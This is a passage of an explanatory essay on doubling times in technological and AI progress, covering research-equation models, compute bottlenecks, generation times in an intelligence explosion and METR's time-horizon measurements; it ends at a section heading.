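A change in the mix of technologies could produce this pattern. The storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and the computing series runs from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The leading technology sets the record, so a newcomer that improves faster eventually takes over the series. This is an extreme form of the drift in a sum. Individual technologies seem to improve more steadily than the records. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which single technologies improve at constant yearly rates over the long term, even if short stretches look like S-curves. Those rates differ widely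 between technologies. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists 14% a year for sending information electrically and 65% for sending it optically, so a switch from copper to glass fibre would shorten the doubling time from about five years to little more than one.

Jim Gray's 1999 paper *What Next?* divides the history of computing into three periods, each with its own doubling time. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with the first transistor machines, and every year from 1985 with large integrated circuits. But a long curve almost always looks like a few straight pieces if you can choose where to cut it. Nagy and colleagues warn against this, and they do not treat their own breaks as technological revolutions. They also offer another explanation, in which each innovation has to wait for the last of many requirements to be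 met. Depending on how the waiting times vary, that process can yield singular, exponential or slower growth.

A constant rate forecasts well over shorter periods. Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* describes a later comparison of forecasting rules across many industries, by members of the same group. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A constant exponential rate was almost as accurate for forecasts up to a few decades ahead. The two rules give the same forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it did for a wide range of products.

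### When a constant doubling time survives

If factors multiply, the overall doubling time is constant whenever each factor's is, even if their doubling times differ. The same is true when the parts' weights stay fixed. If the parts add, or if the slowest part limits the whole, the overall doubling time is constant only when all the parts grow at the same rate or one already dominates. When one part dominates, the lasting doubling time is that part's, and a forecaster who measured the whole before then would have found a different one. A technology with many components can also improve steadily because their irregular advances even out. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) derives this for costs spread evenly over a large number of components.

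AI research mixes these cases. Hardware and software improvements multiply, the contributions of human and AI researchers add, and some tasks have to wait for others, which is why several models of AI research treat the tasks separately. As an example of a mixture, take the 10,000 researchers and the AI that doubles its output every year. Suppose that their thinking initially takes half the time needed for the job, and speeds up in proportion to the total number of human and AI researchers. Experiments take the other half and get 10% faster each year.

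Overall research then speeds up by 10% in the first year and 11% in the tenth. The yearly gain peaks at about 21% in the sixteenth and seventeenth years, as AI labour overtakes human labour, and returns to about 10% by the twenty-fifth, when experiments take up nearly all of the time. The doubling time of the pace of research therefore falls from 7.3 years to about 3.5 and then rises back, even though the individual rates for people, AI and experiments stay constant. AI labour eventually makes research twice as fast as it would have been without it.

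## How much faster does research go with more hardware?

The worked example of the 10,000 researchers assumed that twice as many researchers do their thinking twice as fast. In *Why AI may not foom*, Maxwell made the same assumption about hardware, that an AI finds improvements twice as fast if its chip runs twice as fast or if it has twice as many chips. The claim about faster chips is close to true by definition. Every step of the AI's thinking takes half as long, so it reaches the same result in half the time unless it has to wait for something outside the computer. The claim about more chips holds only if splitting the work among them loses no efficiency.

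The difference matters because hardware has grown mostly in number since clock speeds levelled off.

### A hundred days or a hundred people

One commenter on Maxwell's post expected one smart person with 100 days to solve a problem to do better on most tasks than 100 smart people with one day, and probably better than even 1,000 people with one day. Many steps in solving a problem depend on the results of earlier steps, so nobody can start them early. People who divide up a problem must also explain their results to each other. Computers have to exchange results too, and signals between them take time. Another commenter pointed out that separate AIs, each specialising in one part of a problem, sit farther apart than the parts of a single AI, so communication offsets some of the gain from specialising.

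Thinking faster also has limits. It won't help someone solve a problem that is beyond their ability, and a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments. If a project takes one day of thought and nine days of experiments, thinking a hundred times as fast shortens it from ten days to just over nine. Waiting for experiments limits AI research less than most sciences, because its experiments run on computers and faster chips shorten them too.

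### Amdahl's law and the parallel exponent

Amdahl's law, which described the programmer's working day in the previous section, also covers work that many machines share:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here n is the number of machines and p is the share of the work that they can do in parallel. If p is 90%, two machines finish 1.8 times as fast as one, and 100 machines finish 9.2 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed 10 times, because the remaining tenth of the work takes just as long however many machines there are.

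Economists who model research usually prefer a power law, in which the pace of progress is proportional to n^λ, where n is the number of researchers. The parallel exponent λ is 1 if researchers divide the work perfectly and 0 if extra researchers add nothing. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

| Machines or researchers | Perfect division | Amdahl's law, 90% parallel | Power law, λ = 0.6 |
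|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 63 |

The last two columns cross at about 30 machines. Beyond that point, the power law gives the larger speed-up because it has no ceiling. In Maxwell's example, where the first doubling takes 55 years, a hundredfold increase in hardware would cut that time to under seven months with perfect division, three and a half years under the power law with λ = 0.6, and six years under Amdahl's law.

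Under Amdahl's law, the exponent λ falls as machines are added. It equals the parallel part's share of the running time, which is 0.9 with one machine, 0.82 with two and 0.08 with a hundred. Measuring λ by adding a few researchers could therefore greatly overstate the gain from adding thousands. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related objection to the standard models, which is that a constant λ would let a large enough research force achieve any pace of progress immediately. Epoch AI argues that the ability to use so much research effort at the same time also has to improve, and that forecasts need to account for how quickly it will.

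The two kinds of hardware growth can also combine. If λ is 0.6, a hundredfold increase in computing power makes research 16 times as fast when it all goes into more AI researchers. If it instead goes into ten times as many researchers, each thinking ten times as fast, research goes 40 times as fast, as long as nothing outside the computers slows it down.

### Yudkowsky on speed and population

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the speed of minds and the number of minds as separate investments with separate returns. In this account, the eleventh and twenty-first centuries differ mainly because of a long series of discoveries that had to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor, for example, before someone had discovered electricity. Yudkowsky calls this sequential quality of time "serial causal depth", and computers can fit a great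 deal of it into a short period. People talking without a break for 150,000 years, at one statement every five seconds, would make about 10^12 statements. A processor from 2013 could carry out about 10^14 sequential steps in a day.

Yudkowsky's commercial example is the chipmaker Intel, which spent about 17% of its sales on research. Intel could, with difficulty, have afforded to hire twice as many researchers to try to bring out new chips twice as fast, but it did not. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on discoveries it had yet to make. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

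The value of speed varies between fields. Faster thinking would speed up pure mathematics directly, but it would help astronomy less because astronomers would still have to wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky suggests that if a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, its researchers limit its progress more than its instruments do. Most laboratories close at night, so by this test researchers are usually the tighter limit. Even so, Yudkowsky doubted that faster and faster hardware would drive an intelligence explosion, partly because chips had gained so little serial speed since 2004. Better algorithms that need fewer sequential steps seemed to him a more likely source of speed.

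Yudkowsky illustrates returns on population with a chess game that Garry Kasparov played in 1999 against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part over the internet, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example considerably.

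The larger claim is that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. Yudkowsky's impression was that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had far more scientists. Problems may have been getting harder, or research may be serial by nature, in which case adding more AI researchers would help little. Yudkowsky thought human institutions were the more plausible cause. People can share ideas only through speech and writing, every newcomer needs years of training, and bureaucracies waste good work. AI systems could avoid much of this by copying skills, or even a half-finished train of thought, from one system to another.

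λ may therefore be higher for AI researchers than for people. But the evidence is one person's impression of the pace of science, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and copying has a drawback that the argument passes over. A hundred identical AI systems may all have the same idea and make the same mistake.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual equation for research in 1995. Ord shows what it becomes when AI does all the research:

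dA/dt = δ (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which software efficiency A rises. C is the computing power devoted to research, so C × A is the amount of AI research labour, roughly the number of AI researchers at work. λ is the parallel exponent, and economists call the loss from a λ below 1 the "stepping-on-toes" effect. The difficulty exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so a β of 1 halves it. The constant δ sets the productivity of each researcher.

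Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

The equation treats a faster chip the same as a second chip, so it underestimates the value of speed. It also treats many weak researchers the same as a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The equation is more believable when the AI systems can already do everything a good researcher does and only their number varies.

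### One doubling of compute, and steady growth

Suppose software efficiency is doubling every year, and then the available compute suddenly doubles and stays fixed. If λ is 0.6, the growth rate jumps to 1.5 times its old value and the doubling time falls from twelve months to about eight.

If β is also 0.6, the two effects of rising efficiency cancel and the doubling time stays at eight months, so one purchase of hardware raises the growth rate for as long as the equation holds. If β is larger than λ, the gain fades. With β = 1.2, the growth rate returns to its old value after about ten months, when software efficiency has doubled, and then keeps falling. With β = 0.8, the gain lasts about two and a half years, during which efficiency rises eightfold. If β is smaller than λ, growth keeps accelerating without more hardware.

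Compute normally grows year after year instead of in one jump. When β is larger than λ, steady growth in compute leads to steady growth in software efficiency. For the growth rate to stay constant, the boost from new hardware must exactly offset the rising difficulty:

λ × (growth rate of C) = (β − λ) × (growth rate of A)

In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of A = λ / (β − λ) × growth rate of C

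*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The table shows the long-run result if compute for AI research keeps growing at that rate, AI does all the research, and λ is 0.6.

| Difficulty exponent β | Returns to research, λ/β | Growth rate of A relative to that of C | Doubling time of A |
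|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 1 | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 2 | 3.5 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.3 months |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 6 | 1.2 months |

So software efficiency can have a single doubling time even though extra researchers bring diminishing returns. The doubling time stays the same only while compute grows at a constant rate. When λ and β are close, it is also hard to predict, since lowering β from 0.8 to 0.7 halves it.

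The long-run rate depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but λ also affects how quickly growth settles to that rate. Once growth is near the long-run rate, the gap between them halves in a time equal to compute's doubling time divided by λ. That is about a year if λ is 0.6 and about two years if it is 0.3. A forecaster who measured the doubling time soon after a change in hardware growth would therefore get a figure that was still changing.

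### Why there are few estimates of λ

The same ratio explains why λ is hard to measure. When research effort grows steadily, efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of effort, whoever does the research. Tadepalli points out that data on the two growth rates can therefore be used to estimate the ratio, but not λ or β separately. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, assume that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, so that λ and β are about equal. A sudden doubling of hardware would then double the growth rate if both are 1, but raise it by only 23% if both are 0.3.

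Yudkowsky's argument about science has the same gap. Steady progress by a growing number of scientists is consistent with a low λ, but also with a high β, which would mean that each discovery is harder than the last.

Modellers therefore tend to choose λ first, then work out β from published estimates of the ratio. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this for software research. It starts with λ = 0.4, so doubling research spending raises the pace by 32%. Another calculation in the same documentation uses 0.14, which would give only 10%, so neither figure deserves much weight.

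### Can more researchers make up for too few experiments?

AI companies use their hardware to run AI researchers, to test ideas in experiments, and to train the models they release. The research equation covers only the first use. If better software doubles the number of AI researchers but the hardware for experiments stays the same, there is half as much experiment hardware per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for experiments. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should respond by buying much more compute per employee.

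Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how firms shift between employees and compute as their relative price changes. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by σ%. If σ is above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave σ = 2.58, so researchers and compute looked like good substitutes. Their second model counted experiments instead of raw compute. It assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, or at least grow in proportion to them. As those runs grew, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra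 researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Suppose that researchers and compute start out with equal weight, and that the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ = 2.58, effective research effort rises about 35-fold and, with λ = 0.6, the pace of progress rises about 8.5-fold. If σ = 0, neither rises.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption matters most in the second model, where it makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year. The one-third figure came from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and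 final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the ratio changed over the decade.

The basic result is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the basic model's σ fell to 0.89, just on the bottleneck side of 1, although they describe their robustness checks as giving similar results in every case. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

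If experiments must be run at full size, buying more hardware may not speed up research. A company that doubles its research hardware and also doubles the size of its training runs can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Its models improve because they are larger, but its researchers can't test ideas any faster. They can avoid this limit by learning from small experiments. If a test at one thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same hardware can run a thousand times as many tests.

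Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, but using AI labour could make it cheaper. They also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Many AI agents at once

AI companies have begun to run AI researchers in large numbers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on this.

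The best-known gains are in output per person. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that if researchers spend half their time coding and get no faster at anything else, an eightfold increase in code would speed up research as if each person worked 2.8 times as fast (the square root of 8). This assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If it can't, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8 times. Both figures are calculations, not measurements of research progress, and eight times as much code may be much less than eight times as valuable.

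METR (2026) proposed comparing people and AI agents by what they achieve for a given budget. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If later improvements cost the same, doubling the training speed would take about 70 of them and cost about $170,000. A budget can pay for one agent working for a long time or many working at once, so such results don't isolate λ.

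To measure λ directly, researchers would give the same research problem to one, ten and a hundred agents, with the same hardware for experiments each time. If ten agents finished four times as fast as one, λ would be 0.6 over that range. A hundred agents would then finish 16 times as fast as one if λ stayed constant, but less than six times as fast if the first speedup fell short of tenfold because a fixed part of the work could not be divided among the agents.

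## What happens to the doubling time when AI does the research?

When AI does the research, a better AI is also a better researcher, so each doubling changes how long the next one takes. In the simplest example, the thought experiment about AI researchers that run on ever faster computers, successive doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, … years.

### Solomonoff's growing research community

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a slightly different model, in which the AI researchers become more numerous instead of faster. On Solomonoff's figures, human computer scientists were halving the cost of computing every four years. Adding an equal number of AI researchers would cut that to two years. Two equations describe what follows:

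dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and AI together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. The constant 0.173 is ln 2 / 4, so the human community alone doubles x every four years. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys AI equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity in about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and at a hundredth it takes a little over 21, less than five times as long as at R = 1.

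Solomonoff used the middle case as a forecast for the years after about 2025, when ten thousand human-level machines would cost $100 million and a project might spend $10 million a year on them. The research community would first double in about 5.3 years, and the next three doublings would take 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7 years. Continued this way, the equations give a community of infinite size after about 11 years. Solomonoff took this as a sign that they would break down before that point, and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

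The critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. In terms of the research equation, the model sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so researchers don't get in each other's way and each doubling takes no more work than the last. Solomonoff even suspected that one large machine would gain more than proportionally from extra hardware, because its parts could share ideas far better than people can. That would put λ above 1, whereas economists who model research usually put it below 1.

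The feedback is this strong only if AI does the thinking. Human chip designers also use the chips they design, but faster computers don't make people think faster. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, and doubts that their progress would slow to anything near the 1998 pace.

### How weak can the feedback be?

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), starts from similar assumptions and then weakens them. In the first version, computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, and every unit of knowledge multiplies that power by the same factor. Moravec thought this was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete.

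Suppose instead that computing power only rises in proportion to knowledge. The second unit of knowledge then takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so there is no singularity, and knowledge grows exponentially. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises as the square of knowledge. The second unit then takes a quarter as long as the first, the third takes a ninth as long, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is only about 1.64, so infinitely many units arrive in less than twice the time the first one took.

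Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, considered growth whose rate equals the current level raised to a power only slightly above 1. The singularity then lies far in the future. For example, if the power is 1.01 and a quantity starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, it reaches infinity after a hundred years, and each doubling is only 0.7% shorter than the last. The first thirty doublings, a billion-fold increase, take 18.8 years, compared with 20.7 years if they all took as long as the first. A single doubling time can therefore forecast growth well over an enormous range, even if that growth is singular in theory.

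### Successive doublings with compute fixed

For software, the research equation gives the size of the effect. With compute fixed, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β−λ)

With λ = 1 and β = 0, the multiplier is one half, which gives the series 2, 1, 1/2, …. Maxwell's tiers of improvements follow the same rule with λ = 1, and β = 1 makes each tier twice as hard as the last. The table uses λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 8 months.

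| Difficulty exponent β | Returns to research, r = λ/β | Successive doubling times, in months | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 8, 9.2, 10.6, 12.1, … | 13.5 years | no limit |
| 0.6 | 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8, … | 6.7 years | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 8, 7.5, 7.0, 6.5, … | 5.0 years | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 2 | 8, 6.5, 5.3, 4.3, … | 3.1 years | 3.6 years |

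Each doubling takes 15% longer than the last in the top row, 7% less time when β is 0.5, and 19% less time when β is 0.3. Growth accelerates whenever r is above 1, which happens exactly when λ exceeds β. An r above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

How sharply growth accelerates depends on λ as well as r. The multiplier can also be written as 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), so a larger λ makes doubling times shrink faster when r is above 1 and lengthen faster when r is below 1. If r is 2 and λ is 1, each doubling is 29% shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into 2.3 years. If λ is 0.3 instead, each is only 10% shorter, and they take just under seven years.

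The rows also differ less at first than their long-run behaviour suggests. Growth slows for ever in the top row and becomes infinite when β is 0.5, yet the second doubling takes 9.2 months in the top row and 7.5 months when β is 0.5. A thousandfold improvement takes 13.5 years and 5 years respectively, a difference that matters a great deal for planning but is still much smaller than the long-run contrast suggests.

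### Are returns to research above 1?

The best-known argument that they may be is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating on its own while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown.

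One of Eth and Davidson's comparisons covers computer algorithms of every kind. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on very large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. They advise particular caution about this figure, which is warranted because most programmers do not work on improving algorithms.

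They then adjust the estimates for AI upwards. Gains from more efficient training multiply with other gains, such as those from better prompts and better tools around a model, and this could raise r by up to a factor of two. Measures of efficiency also miss much of the value of new abilities, and accounting for it could plausibly double r again. Overall, they guess that r is between 1 and 4. Such values would not be unusual for computing. Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware historically and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high.

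All of this progress took place while compute was growing, which is the main difficulty with applying it to a period of fixed compute. Growing compute allowed more and larger experiments and let researchers look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. With λ = 0.6, each doubling would take 52% longer than the last at the bottom of that range and 19% less time at the top.

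So the estimate does not settle whether the doubling time would shrink or grow, and the adjustments in both directions rest largely on judgement. A short run of better measurements would not settle it either. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If β were 0.5, five doublings would shorten the doubling time from 8 months to 5.7, which is still inside that interval.

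The value of r must also fall eventually, because there is a limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability, since humans were only the first species intelligent enough to do science. In Forethought's later model, r drops by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, the model's median, and the limit is 36 doublings away (a 70-billion-fold improvement), progress speeds up for only the first six doublings, by which point r has fallen to 1.

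With λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of 8 months, the doubling time in this example falls to just over six months before it starts to rise. The first thirteen doublings all take between six and eight months. A forecaster who assumed a steady seven months would be fairly accurate throughout an 8,000-fold improvement, even though r started above 1 and ended below it.

### Generation time

In the equations so far, feedback is continuous. If the software becomes a tenth of a percent better, every AI researcher immediately becomes a tenth of a percent more productive. Ord points out that real feedback works in steps. A company has to find improvements, build them into a new system, often train it for months, and put it to work before the system can contribute to its successor.

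Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed near its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People rarely notice such short steps, and a smooth curve describes them well enough. It describes steps that last months less well.

The generation time is the time one trip round the loop takes, from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Ord relates it to the doubling time as follows:

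D = T / log₂(A_new / A_old)

where D is the doubling time, T is the generation time, and A_old and A_new are the levels before and after one trip round the loop. The logarithm counts the doublings in that trip. A loop that doubles its input in one second and a loop that quadruples its input in two seconds both have a doubling time of one second. That makes the doubling time a convenient summary, but it hides a difference that decides whether growth can become infinite.

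Suppose every generation takes one year and squares the level it started from. Starting at 2, the level goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. That is one doubling in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth, so the doubling time is 12 months, then 6, 3 and 1.5. The doubling time also keeps halving in the series 2, 1, 1/2, …, but there it halves after every doubling rather than once a year. After ten years, the level in this example has doubled 1,023 times and is still finite.

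This holds under any rule for improvement. If each generation takes a year, only a finite number fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that the same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero therefore produces super-exponential growth, but not necessarily a singularity.

Suppose that improved AI researchers start work in generations, once every six months, instead of continuously. In the bottom row of the table, where λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, continuous feedback makes software efficiency infinite after 43 months. With six-month generations, efficiency is about 180 times its starting level after 42 months, 740,000 times after five years, and two million billion times after six. In the long run, each generation brings r times as many doublings as the one before, which here means twice as many.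 Growth is still explosive, but the delay removes the singularity and postpones the explosive part by a year or two.

### When growth becomes infinite

Ord proves that growth through such a loop is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- *The Zeno condition.* The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The name comes from the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps.
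- *The boundlessness condition.* The level must pass every finite value if the loop repeats often enough.

Both conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient. The level can't reach infinity in a finite number of generations, and it can't reach infinity in any number of generations if it has a ceiling.

A singularity needs the gradient of the curve, its rise divided by its run, to become infinite. With separate generations, this has to come from shortening the run, which is the time each generation takes. Each generation needs to achieve less than most people expect. It can add the same fixed amount every time, or even 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, because the sum of that series has no upper limit.

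Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme processes. If the first generation of one takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Each generation multiplies the level by 2 raised to the power of the current level. Starting from 1, the level is a 620-digit number after two years and one month. Yet growth is not singular, because the generation times sum to infinity and so the level never becomes infinite in a finite time.

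In the other process, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to the level. The generation times add up to about 100.6 years, so the level is infinite by then, but in year 99 it is still only about 400. For planning over the next decade, the process that never becomes infinite is therefore a much greater concern.

The theorem therefore classifies processes by their behaviour at infinity, and gives little information about how fast they grow before then. Ord acknowledges this dependence, and hopes but cannot guarantee that such classifications remain useful for processes that stop earlier. The more practical result is that super-exponential growth without a singularity, which is rare in continuous models, becomes the normal case when generations have a minimum length. It then happens whenever doubling the level more than doubles what the next generation adds.

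### Can generations keep getting shorter?

The loops in AI research differ greatly in length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, while improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around itself in seconds. Ord expects this fastest loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same, and thinks every loop needs some minimum time to produce an improvement.

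*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) responds to this objection by arguing that training can get shorter. Training a leading model took about three months at the time. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good model in half the time. It can therefore use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training.

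Davidson's central estimate was that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company uses to halve the training time. Each doubling then takes 11% less time than the last, instead of 13% less. Retraining slows the acceleration more in more extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, as in the series 2, 1, 1/2, …, retraining makes it double with every second one, and each doubling takes 29% less time than the last instead of 50% less.

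Those figures assume that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training still takes 100 days. Software in the model then reaches infinity in about five months without retraining and about 16 months with it, or about ten months with retraining if the initial training run takes 30 days. The model can still reach infinity with retraining because it lets the AI absorb improvements continuously, but it couldn't if training runs had a fixed minimum length.

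Davidson and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because Davidson expects other limits to stop growth before it becomes infinite, and Ord accepts that generations could become much shorter. The open question is how much shorter. Cutting a three-month training run to a single day takes a 90-fold reduction, or about six and a half doublings of efficiency used only for speed. That is feasible if dozens of doublings are available, but it also requires that a company can divide the training among its chips well enough, that testing the new model doesn't take longer than training it, and that no other step in the loop has to take longer.

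### From human speed to machine speed

If generation time has a minimum, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. Progress would be exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as AI shortens the generation time. Once generation time reaches its minimum, progress would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it levels off near a ceiling.

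Suppose each generation doubles software efficiency, so that generation time and doubling time are the same. When people do the research, a generation takes 12 months. A single doubling time describes this phase well as long as research effort and compute keep growing steadily, but it contains no information about how short a generation could become once AI does the research.

Then AI begins to take over the research, and each generation is 10% shorter than the one before, until generations reach the minimum of one month after 24 generations and a little over nine years. The doubling time is not constant during this phase, but the 10% reduction is, and a forecaster who knew it could predict the whole acceleration except for its end. Without the minimum, the shrinking generations would add up to exactly ten years, and growth would then be infinite. With it, software efficiency after ten years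 is about 8.6 billion times its starting level, compared with 1,024 times if the original 12-month doubling time had continued.

The doubling time alone can't show when this acceleration will stop, because it combines the length of each generation with the number of doublings it achieves. A fall from 12 months to 6 could mean that each generation takes half as long, or that it takes as long as before and achieves twice as many doublings. Only the first change brings the generation time closer to its minimum. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

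Once generations take a month each, efficiency doubles every month and a single doubling time works again. This is similar to Hanson's view of takeoff as a switch from one exponential to another, except that a long acceleration separates the two. The new doubling time may not last long. If the ceiling is a million times the efficiency at the start of this phase, monthly doublings would reach it in 20 months.

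Ord regards this machine-speed exponential as plausible but not certain. Growth is exponential only if each generation multiplies the level by the same factor. If each generation only adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the generation time stops falling, and doubling times get longer. If each generation brings more doublings than the last, growth stays super-exponential. The exponential phase may never happen, because the software could reach its ceiling while generations are still getting shorter.

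Ord's simplest model of software approaching a ceiling is an S-curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the available room already used. If the doubling time starts at one month, that figure stays accurate for surprisingly long. Going from one sixteenth of the ceiling to one eighth takes 1.1 months, and going from one eighth to a quarter takes 1.2. Going from a quarter to half takes 1.6 months, and the next doubling never finishes because the software gets ever closer to the ceiling without reaching it.

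## Do measurements of AI show one doubling time?

The best-known measured doubling time in AI is for the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months.

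### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection, drawn mostly from software engineering and AI research. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is

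chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The hour is a measure of difficulty, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

METR then plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

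### From seven months to under four

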